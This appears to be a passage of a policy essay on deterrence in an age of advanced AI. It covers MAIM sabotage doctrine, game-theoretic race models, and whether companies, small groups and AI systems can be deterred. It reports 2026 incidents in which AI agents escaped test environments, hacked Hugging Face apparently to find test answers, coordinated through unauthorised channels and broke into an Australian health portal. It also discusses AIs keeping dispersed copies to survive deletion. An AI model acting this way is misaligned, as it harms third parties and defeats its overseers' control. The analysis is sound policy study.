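Under MAD, both sides can own the dangerous technology and a state retaliates only if the other uses it, whereas under MAIM a state attacks a rival that has not attacked anyone, because of what the rival may soon be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference, calling MAIM pre-emption and comparing it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear attribution and a retaliatory force that survives attack, and conclude that MAIM lacks or may lack all seven. Hendrycks and Khoja reply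 that pre-emption does not need some of these features. They argue that the means of sabotage need not survive a first strike, because the sabotage comes first, and that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it.

The reply also makes the Cold War a weaker precedent for MAIM. The superpowers kept the peace while leaving each other's weapons programmes mostly alone, and neither bombed the other's missile factories. The closer precedent is governments' attempts to stop weaker countries from getting the bomb, such as Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Unlike China and the United States, Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

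In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's researcher Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial convinces an opponent that its action will fail, while punishment convinces it that the consequences will outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. The first four rungs of the ladder are denial, and only the fifth, attacks on things unrelated to AI, is clearly punishment.

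In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that denial alone gives a state little reason to comply. At worst, a state that defies the threat has its programme destroyed, which leaves it roughly where it would be if it had complied and halted the programme itself, so it may as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that if it also refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but states can slow a rival and learn its intentions without deterring it. MAIM is therefore mainly a standing policy of prevention. It deters only to the extent that a government wants to avoid wasting the money or fears the most severe forms of escalation.

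### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can only sabotage what it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China could follow the other's progress well enough. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

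Arnold's second worry is that a breakthrough might come and go before analysts understood it. A third is the number of places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models. Chinese agencies have an easier task than American ones, because American companies are open and badly protected, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that watches its own people. Finally, the spying may itself cause trouble, because an agent who copies a rival's research plans to assess their danger is also stealing them, and each side has good reason to feed the other false information.

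Missing a real bid for superintelligence or attacking a harmless project could be disastrous. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspicious-looking projects are real bids, and that analysts recognise 90 per cent of those but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would sound 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be wrong. A government might still attack. If it regards domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and expects to lose 20 by attacking, an attack looks worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20 per cent, and after an alarm that chance is 32 per cent. Inspections matter so much to the scheme because they could reduce false alarms. If only 1 per cent of harmless projects raised an alarm, more than four alarms in five would be correct.

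Arnold also describes a spiral like the one between Schelling's householder and burglar. Each government thinks it will be attacked if its rival believes it is close to superintelligence, so it had better attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but deny that it counts against MAIM in particular. Without MAIM, they argue, a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would have the same bad information but no agreed escalation ladder, and would be more likely to panic. They think that on most forecasts an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check the evidence again.

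MAIM's defenders are right that doing without it would not make rivals' progress easier to see. But they assume that governments would attack anyway. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, puts the chance that China will take the threat of superintelligence seriously enough at about 70 per cent. The paper's reason for doubt is that Chinese officials may still regard talk of decisive advantages as futuristic. If they do, a public doctrine that treats AI research as grounds for sabotage could create a danger that did not exist before.

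### Where to draw the line

Abecassis disagrees about what exactly a state would be forbidden to do. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it, and must have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the threatened government must weigh harms against benefits. He thinks MAIM most clearly fails the conditions about red lines.

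A line drawn at fully automated AI research comes very late, because by the time AI systems are doing all the work, the step to something that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be short. The line is also hard to locate, since models help with a little more research each year and no single step looks decisive. An earlier line, drawn at models that could automate research, would have to cover much harmless work, because a model trained to be good at ordinary programming becomes good at AI research too.

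Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross the line, yet without inspections they cannot tell which projects have crossed it. They could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary industry, but that would look like blackmail.

He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Outsiders can see these, and an attack on them would be more likely to succeed. But such a line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI as well as the dangers.

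Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still influence behaviour. Continued talks could clarify the lines, and if talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. They also accept that an earlier line might be necessary if a recursion were very quick.

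Their examples suit a state that wants to discourage extreme behaviour. But a government deciding whether to approve its next large training run needs to know whether that particular run will get its data centre attacked. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could carry this information if both governments wanted it to.

### Sabotage between nuclear powers

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier copy. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on chips of different designs in many buildings would be harder, and the operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. He reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American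 and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both programmes continued more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even missiles, stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

The delay depends on how much work each attack destroys. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and an attack every six months destroys two months of it. The project then takes 34 months. To prevent any lasting progress, each attack would have to destroy all the work done in the previous six months. If both sides suffer the same delays, the order in which they finish does not change.

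Delay could still be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate, and it need not involve destroying anything. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a rival's model weights is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would be less provocative than a missile strike, but it would put a dangerous model in two countries' hands instead of one, and it would not reduce the risk of losing control.

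Wildeford and Delaney think the gravest problem is that the victim could deter the sabotage. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer a risk of American domination in the future to a risk of nuclear war now. The United States could exploit this by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects while hardening and concealing them. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines.

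Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat of a nuclear response as evidence that vague red lines work, but it also counts against their proposal. If fear of that response has kept China from attacking the American power grid, it should also keep China from attacking an American data centre and the power station beside it. A state can avoid this problem only by limiting itself to covert sabotage low on the escalation ladder, which is the least likely to stop a rival's AI project.

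Both sides' nuclear weapons create a further dilemma for a country considering sabotage. If it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after its rival built superintelligence, it could lose the AI race without being conquered, and sabotage would hardly be worth a war. If superintelligence would take away its ability to retaliate, it has a strong reason to attack, but it has to do so before the superintelligence exists, while its rival can still retaliate. The risk of nuclear war is about the same in both cases.

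Rehman and colleagues worry that a state might strike too soon on poor intelligence, and they call the threat of such a strike "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. Each government would presumably describe itself as the defender. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They claim that escalation ladders and inspections would make such a war less likely than an unregulated race would.

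*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The exercises Abecassis describes do seem to settle, but into constant low-level sabotage and continued racing. Even if that outcome were stable, it would be a poor foundation for a long peace.

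### A race in which disaster does not deter

Nuclear war frightens leaders partly because they can avoid it by not attacking. Tan argues that superintelligence may be different, since a country that holds back can still suffer from the disaster that a rival causes. His model has two players competing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let π be the chance that the AGI does what its owner wants, V the value of a success, S the share of that value the follower receives, I the leader's investment, and D the loss to each player if the AGI turns out to be uncontrollable. The payoffs are

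- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A player who compares leading with following therefore ignores it, and prefers to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

If π = 0.5, V = 50, D = 100, I = 1, and the follower gets nothing (S = 0), the leader expects −26 and the follower −50. Each player would therefore rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the disaster is ten times as bad (D = 1,000), the leader expects −476 and the follower −500, so leading is still better by 24.

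Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the suicide region. In the example, a player wants to lead once V exceeds 2, but leading brings an expected gain only once V exceeds 102. The formula for the second figure also gives the threshold for a nuclear first strike. In the nuclear standoff, a leader's choice depends on that threshold because waiting preserves the status quo, whereas in the AGI race it only measures how foolish the race is. A worse disaster widens the region, which stretches from 2 to 1,002 when D rises to 1,000.

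Players who think they are more careful than their rivals behave even worse. Suppose a government believes its own AGI would have a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. If the loss from a disaster, D, is 100, leading reduces the government's expected loss by 10, far more than the investment of 1. The government would deploy first even if a successful AGI were worth nothing. This is a serious danger between rivals with different value systems, because each side tends to think the other reckless.

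These conclusions assume that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. The follower's payoff is what a player receives when the other side deploys, so the model compares racing with losing the race. It leaves out the case in which nobody deploys, where each player would get zero and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan says his model describes a race already under way, and he contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players first choose whether to race. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the expected disaster outweighs the advantage of being first.

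Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also start from the earlier stage. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible because each country's behaviour affects the other's. A government that starts racing may cause a rival to race that otherwise would not have. They recommend cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

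MAIM can be understood as an attempt to change Tan's game by giving the follower an alternative to waiting. Suppose sabotage stops any project with probability m, whoever started it, and the state behind the project also suffers a penalty P, such as attacks on its other industries. The disaster term still cancels out, but a player now wants to lead only if V exceeds (I + P) / ((1 − m)π). With π at 0.5, S at 0 and I at 1, the thresholds are as follows.

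| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Threshold with no other penalty | Threshold with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 102 |
| 50% | 4 | 204 |
| 90% | 20 | 1,020 |
| 99% | 200 | 10,200 |

If the only penalty is losing the project, even sabotage that works nine times in ten leaves the threshold at 20, well below the 50 that success was worth in the example. This supports Abecassis's conclusion that MAIM would have to rely on punishment to be strong enough. But punishment is also the part most likely to lead to war, and the table leaves out the harm the saboteur would suffer in return.

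### What if the loser can still retaliate?

Tan sets S at about zero because he expects the first country with AGI to dominate the other completely, which leaves the loser with "no credible threat of a second strike". The doubts about a fully disarming strike apply here too, and IAPS concludes that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt at one.

The winner would gain less if the loser kept its nuclear weapons and could still retaliate. Suppose AGI's value of 50 in the example consists of 40 from being able to dominate the rival and 10 from faster economic growth. The threat of retaliation would remove the 40, but the remaining 10 is still above the threshold of 2, so the race goes on. Retaliation also gives no protection from an AGI that nobody controls, so the suicide region remains.

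A surviving second strike also affects how long each side is willing to wait, which the threshold alone does not capture. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe system rises with the time τ spent on safety research, as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, one year of research gives a 39 per cent chance of safety and four years give 86 per cent. A government that expects defeat to mean subjugation will be reluctant to spend the extra three years, while one that expects to be poorer but still independent has much less reason to skip them.

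Losing the race to advanced AI may also be less permanent than the model implies. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper for RAND, suggests that countries that lose could later overtake the winner if they cope better with accidents, misuse and disruption. This is more plausible if AI advances gradually than if the winner can disarm everyone else within weeks.

Tan proposes raising S by treaty. If the loser received half the value of AGI, neither side would gain by being first, and the threshold would become infinite. In the example, a share of about 49.5 per cent would be enough to stop anyone deploying before it was worthwhile for both countries together. Tan also proposes that developers put up money they would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system, but admits that nobody could pay the amount needed, which is twice D. Verification alone would calm the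 early stages but might make the last stage worse, because a country that could see its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the value of AGI removes the reason for that rush, but the loser has to trust a far stronger winner to pay. That promise would be easier to believe if the loser's second-strike capability survived.

### Rivals preserved short of superintelligence

If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worked, several powers with incompatible values would survive because the threat of sabotage would keep each of them from building an AI that could end the competition. They would not need a guardian or an agreement about how people should live. The arrangement would be a modus vivendi like that of the Cold War, and it would depend on each side's laboratories remaining vulnerable to sabotage.

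MAIM would constrain the rivals more than nuclear deterrence did. Each superpower could build whatever weapons it liked at home as long as it did not use them, and both promised in 1972 not to interfere in the other's internal affairs. Under MAIM, foreign spies or inspectors would watch domestic research, and a foreign government could veto it. Only states able to carry out sabotage would have that veto. Brazil, for example, could not stop an American superintelligence project it thought too dangerous, or a Chinese attack on one it hoped would bring medical advances.

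MAIM would also favour whoever is ahead when the freeze begins. Wildeford and Delaney object that it would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. A Chinese official might likewise object to losing the chance to use AI to promote China's political values. For anyone who wants time to reflect, the freeze is partly an advantage, since the two value systems would have to keep competing by persuasion and example. But people would also wait longer for any cures or wealth that superintelligence might bring. The case for waiting is stronger if the risk of losing control of AI is high, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it is.

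The freeze could not last for centuries. If better software halved the electricity needed to build a given system every year, a project that needs a gigawatt today would need about a megawatt in ten years, and a government could hide that in an ordinary industrial building. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the freeze would hold for some years, until states could move to a regime they could verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves open the possibility of a supervised recursion later. The parties would then have a short time under MAIM to decide together what the resulting system should value, which is the question the long reflection is supposed to answer.

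Some of the more recent work at RAND moves away from threats. Mazarr, one of MAIM's first critics, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Karl Mueller, another early critic of MAIM, draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Nuclear planners use "riding out" an attack to mean absorbing it and still being able to respond. For AI, this means making a country's AI industry resilient enough that a rival has little to gain from attacking it.

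The rideout strategy is closer to the logic of a secure second strike than MAIM is, and the two conflict. MAIM needs each side to leave its AI projects exposed, while the rideout strategy would have the United States make its own harder to disrupt, so a government cannot fully do both. Resilience at home also does not stop a rival from building a superintelligence, so it protects pluralism only if a country can remain independent after its rival builds one first. If it can, rival systems might coexist with advanced AI on both sides, an outcome MAIM is designed to prevent.

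## Which AI-empowered actors can be deterred

Most proposals for sabotage, resilience and nuclear retaliation focus on the governments of the United States and China. But the fifth premise of the argument from precedent concerns AI-empowered actors in general, which may also be companies, small groups or AI systems. A threat that restrains a government may have no effect on these other actors.

### What a threat needs in order to work

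Retaliation can deter an actor that meets four conditions:

1. Others can identify it as the source of an attack.
2. It values something that they can put at risk.
3. It believes that they are able and willing to carry out the threat.
4. It controls its own forces, so that if it decides not to attack, no attack happens.

An anonymous arsonist fails the first condition. The owner of a dog that no longer obeys fails the fourth, because threatening the owner will not stop the dog from biting.

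The two superpowers met the first two conditions easily. Radar and satellites could trace a missile to the country that launched it, and each government had only one serious suspect. Both had cities, industries and institutions they did not want to lose. Making threats believable was harder, especially threats made on behalf of allies, but neither side was ever sure enough that the other would hold back to attack it.

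Control was the weakest of the four. In December 1960 members of Congress touring NATO bases found German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit locks to the nuclear weapons they kept in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code from higher command. The superpowers spent years making themselves fully deterrable, and new kinds of rival would have to do the same.

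### Governments, and a ruler who needs nobody

A government armed with AI still has territory, people and institutions to lose, so it meets the second condition. AI weakens the other three. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that attacks can be hard to attribute. Everyone would notice a large missile strike, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay covert. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. They also point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments might each expect to win.

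This uncertainty could have a calming effect. Fearon suggests that if both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, which makes starting one riskier. But the effect disappears if one side can find all the intrusions in its own systems while disabling the other's.

Control matters more when software acts by itself. If a government lets AI agents operate inside foreign networks, the agents may carry out an attack that the government decided against.

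Nuclear deterrence also relied on leaders caring whether millions of their citizens died. Some cared for the citizens' own sake, but every leader also needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI could remove that need. Fearon cites a scenario by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project builds an AI workforce that is loyal to one person and may control armies of robots and drones. Such a ruler could lose half the country's cities and still keep most of its income and army if the data centres, power stations and factories survived.

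A ruler who is indifferent to his people can be easy to deter if he fears for himself, because other governments can threaten him and his hold on power instead. American planners once reasoned in a similar way. In July 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of control, partly because his advisers thought Soviet leaders valued these more than their citizens' lives. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than any other government cares about removing him.

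Threatening to kill the ruler also has problems. He may be safe in a bunker, and killing him may remove the only person who can order a ceasefire. An ageing ruler has less to lose than a young one, unless he hopes that AI will let him live for centuries. If the other side still targets cities, citizens may die in the retaliation even though the threat to them never influenced the ruler.

### Companies, and two incidents in 2026

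A company has an address, assets, executives who fear prison and a government that can punish it, all of which should make it a good target for threats. But two incidents in 2026 showed that a company can still fail the tests of identification and control.

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, with the usual safeguards reduced. Many of the key events took place between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intruder, stopped it and disclosed the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. For several days, OpenAI had not known this itself. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline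 of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), it found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Nobody at OpenAI had chosen to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and communicated through channels the company had not authorised. A threat against OpenAI therefore could not have influenced a decision to attack, but it could have influenced how carefully managers supervised the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were escaping from test environments.

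The Australian government took much longer to learn of a smaller intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. All the dates are in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending fails to get data from one agency, then breaks into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
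| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of past runs, records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told |

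The Australian government did not know for 84 days that an OpenAI agent had entered its health portal, and it found out only because OpenAI wrote to it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

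The incident did little damage, but an agent that entered a rival's network could cause more trouble. Australia, an American ally, treated the matter as a company's failure. Chinese officials who found an American company's agent in a ministry's computers might reasonably suspect American intelligence, and would have no quick way to check. The incidents probably make identifying who is responsible look easier than it is, because OpenAI searched its own records and admitted responsibility, which a company or government that had attacked on purpose would not do.

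Australia is responding by making AI companies easier to deter. In November Albanese accepted all of an official review's recommendations, including prompt, compulsory incident reporting. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the review also proposed making it a crime for a company to develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law, and police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

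The proposed offence would punish carelessness, which is the part of the problem that managers control. Without the reporting rule, a company may gain by keeping quiet. Suppose outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering an incident, and the company would then lose $50 million. Silence would cost the company $5 million on average, so it will hide the incident if reporting would cost $8 million. If the law protected prompt reporters from most penalties and cut that cost to $3 million, reporting would be cheaper than silence. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give such protection.

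OpenAI's later conduct suggests that pressure can work. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and has an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

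Laws of this kind depend on a government stronger than the company. They provide no comparable control over a company that its own government protects, and would fail entirely against one that had become more powerful than every government.

### Small groups with AI-aided weapons

Fearon expects AI to leave nuclear deterrence between states intact, and worries more about individuals and small groups. He writes that if AI let people everywhere make and release deadly pathogens, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. If one person in a million wanted to, that would be 8,000 people. If AI gave only one in a hundred of them the necessary skill, 80 people could do it, and deterring 79 would still leave one willing and able to release a pathogen.

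Investigators may not find the attacker in time, or at all. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI took until August 2008 to name a suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, who had killed himself a few days earlier. The National Research Council later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

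A group may also have nothing a government can usefully threaten. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader prophesied the end of the world, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. It had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to kill people with biological agents had failed. Police already suspected the cult and searched its premises two days after the attack. The prospect of arrest and execution had not deterred its leaders.

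Groups that want money are easier to deter. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide hacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the fuel for the American East Coast. After the American government got involved, DarkSide said it only wanted to make money and did not mean to cause problems for society. Within about a week it announced that it was closing.

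A government can sometimes deter a state from sheltering a hostile group. The United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for harbouring al-Qaeda, and other governments saw that they could face the same response. Threatening host states works less well against people who need no training camps and can rent computing power under a false name.

Fearon is slightly less worried about governments with biological weapons, because they can retaliate against each other, agree to controls, and have to keep their own people from getting sick. He hopes that the United States and China will find a common interest in keeping such weapons from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. This would be harder than it was with nuclear weapons because, as he acknowledges, biology and AI have huge peaceful uses and outsiders would find violations hard to detect. Deterrence between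 governments might still help indirectly, by keeping them secure enough to cooperate.

### AI systems with goals of their own

An AI system might itself become a party to the balance of deterrence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Such a system might be a single agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a corporation or government made up of AIs. He excludes much weaker systems, which could do little harm, and much stronger ones, which would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

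Goldstein starts with an argument for peace. Suppose humanity and a group of AIs dispute a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, but the war destroys 20 per cent of it. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. Because war destroys resources the two sides could have shared, most conflicts end in a bargain.

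He then gives reasons why humans and AIs might fail to reach a bargain. One is that they may disagree about who would win a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, and each side believes it has an 80 per cent chance of victory, each expects to gain 64 per cent of the original resources by fighting. Together they expect 128 per cent, so no division of the resources can satisfy both. A bargain is possible only if their estimates of their own chances of victory add up to at most 125 per cent.

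Goldstein argues that the two sides are likely to disagree about their chances of winning, since they would have no earlier war to learn from. An AI's test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, and weapons designed to hurt people might be useless against software. People who assume that an AI can only be a docile tool will put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent and see no need to bargain.

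Even two sides that agreed about the odds might fight if the odds were about to change. Suppose the AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and will have an 80 per cent chance in each of the next ten years. The sides divide resources worth 1 every year, and the winner of a war gets all the resources from then on, less a fifth lost to the war. By fighting now, humans expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 6.16 over the eleven years. If they wait, the AIs can demand at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in every later year, leaving humans at most 0.36. Even if the AIs gave up everything this year, humans would get at most 1 + 10 × 0.36 = 4.6. They would do better to attack now, and AIs that saw this coming might strike first.

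AIs could promise not to use any strength they gain later, but humans would have little reason to believe them. Goldstein notes that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps in ability are the most dangerous. Some disputes would also be about power itself. An off-switch makes an AI weaker and a right to improve itself makes it stronger, so a compromise on either changes each side's bargaining position in the next negotiation. But Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments. If people could reliably inspect an AI's goals, its promises might deserve more trust than a politician's.

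Goldstein's last reason bears most directly on retaliation. Human enemies can limit a war because both have cities and civilians, and each can spare the other's in return. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people. In Goldstein's simple game, limited war and total war could each be self-sustaining. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and without familiar limits to respect, neither side has much reason to expect that.

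AIs also do badly on the four conditions. An AI can act through stolen accounts or through people who do not know whom they are working for, so its victims may not identify it. If it cares only about achieving a goal, it may lose almost nothing when one copy of it is destroyed. It could also protect itself as a country protects its missile force, by keeping copies in separate places so that losing one does not make losing the others more likely. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of being found and deleted, the chance of deleting all of them is 35 per cent with ten copies and about 0.5 per cent with fifty.

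People could threaten to switch off the data centres that an AI runs on, but a society that depended on AI for its food supply and hospitals would badly hurt itself by doing so, and the AI would know that. An AI might have less trouble than a government in controlling those who act for it, because identical copies may reach the same decision in the same situation. Copies that had been trained further might not keep to that decision.

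AI agents can already act together without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in the July attack through what Fortune calls a secret messaging board. OpenAI describes them as fixated on solving the test, so the attack is not evidence that they had lasting goals of their own.

Goldstein wants people to give AIs something to lose. He suggests property and contract rights, so that AIs profit from trade, and perhaps a territory such as Antarctica. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined a published list setting out the retaliation for each attack. Goldstein adapts the idea by pairing each human city with a computing centre that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. But AIs could also use property and territory to fight, so granting them might produce the power shift that Goldstein warns about.

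### What the actor wants

Two actors with identical weapons can respond differently to the same threat. Suppose an actor holds 40 per cent of the world's resources. Going to war would give it a 60 per cent chance of winning everything and a 40 per cent chance of losing everything, and would destroy a fifth of the total.

An actor that controls 40 per cent of all resources might have a 60 per cent chance of taking everything in a war that destroys a fifth of those resources. If its satisfaction grows in proportion to what it controls, war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to it and peace only 0.4, so it attacks. Retaliation would have to destroy more than a third of all resources to deter it. If the actor instead wants a secure 30 per cent and cares little for more, it stays at peace, because it already has what it wants and war would bring a 40 per cent chance of losing it.

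The contented actor becomes dangerous when its share is no longer secure. If it thought a rival's progress in AI left it with only an even chance of keeping its 30 per cent, it would prefer a war it had a 60 per cent chance of winning. Reassurance, such as a treaty it can verify, may restrain it more than a larger threat would.

An actor that values resources in proportion to their quantity is hard to deter when the prize is very large. If it holds 10 per cent of a future that includes other star systems, it will accept any gamble with a better than one-in-ten chance of winning the whole, and nuclear weapons could not destroy the resources in those systems. But it would prefer a certain 15 per cent to a 12 per cent chance of everything, so its rivals could avoid a war by offering it a larger share, provided it trusted them to deliver it. A world of many easily satisfied actors would still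 be safer than one of a few insatiable ones.

The threat of retaliation makes attacking more attractive to an actor that welcomes death for its cause. In Tan's formula for the prize that would justify a first strike, the damage from retaliation, D, is negative for such an actor because it sees martyrdom as a reward. If the attack costs 1 and has an even chance of success, and D is −10, the threshold prize is −8, so the actor would attack even if there were nothing to win.

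Few actors are indifferent to their own destruction, and some only sound as if they are. In November 1957 Mao told a meeting of Communist parties in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. But once China had nuclear weapons, it promised never to use them first and kept a small arsenal for decades. On the night of 26 October 1962, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev urging him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded Cuba, although Cuba would have been destroyed. Khrushchev controlled the missiles and removed them. If Castro had controlled them, American threats to Moscow might not have been enough to prevent their use.

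Even people who are willing to die usually want their cause to succeed. "Deterring Terrorism" (2006), by the political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva, argues that governments can threaten the political goals of terrorist groups, and that financiers and organisers often value their own lives even when the bombers do not. This approach works on movements with political goals but does little to deter someone who wants the world to end.

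### From two actors to twenty

Two actors form one pair, five form ten, and twenty form 190. In general, n actors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table assumes that every pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to war each year, independently of the others.

| Actors | Pairs | Chance of at least one war in a year | Chance of no war in 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 96% |
| 5 | 10 | 1% | 64% |
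| 20 | 190 | 17% | 0.02% |

For twenty actors to be as safe as two, each pair's yearly risk would have to fall to about one in 190,000. Real pairs differ in risk, and most have nothing to fight about. Brazil and Nigeria, for example, would add almost no risk however well armed they were. But a war between one pair can draw in others, and the table leaves out that risk.

A larger number of actors also makes it more likely that at least one cannot be deterred. If each has a 3 per cent chance of being such an actor, the chance of at least one is 6 per cent with two actors and 46 per cent with twenty. Attackers also become harder to identify. With twenty actors, the victim of an anonymous attack has nineteen suspects instead of the one or two that Brodie had in mind.

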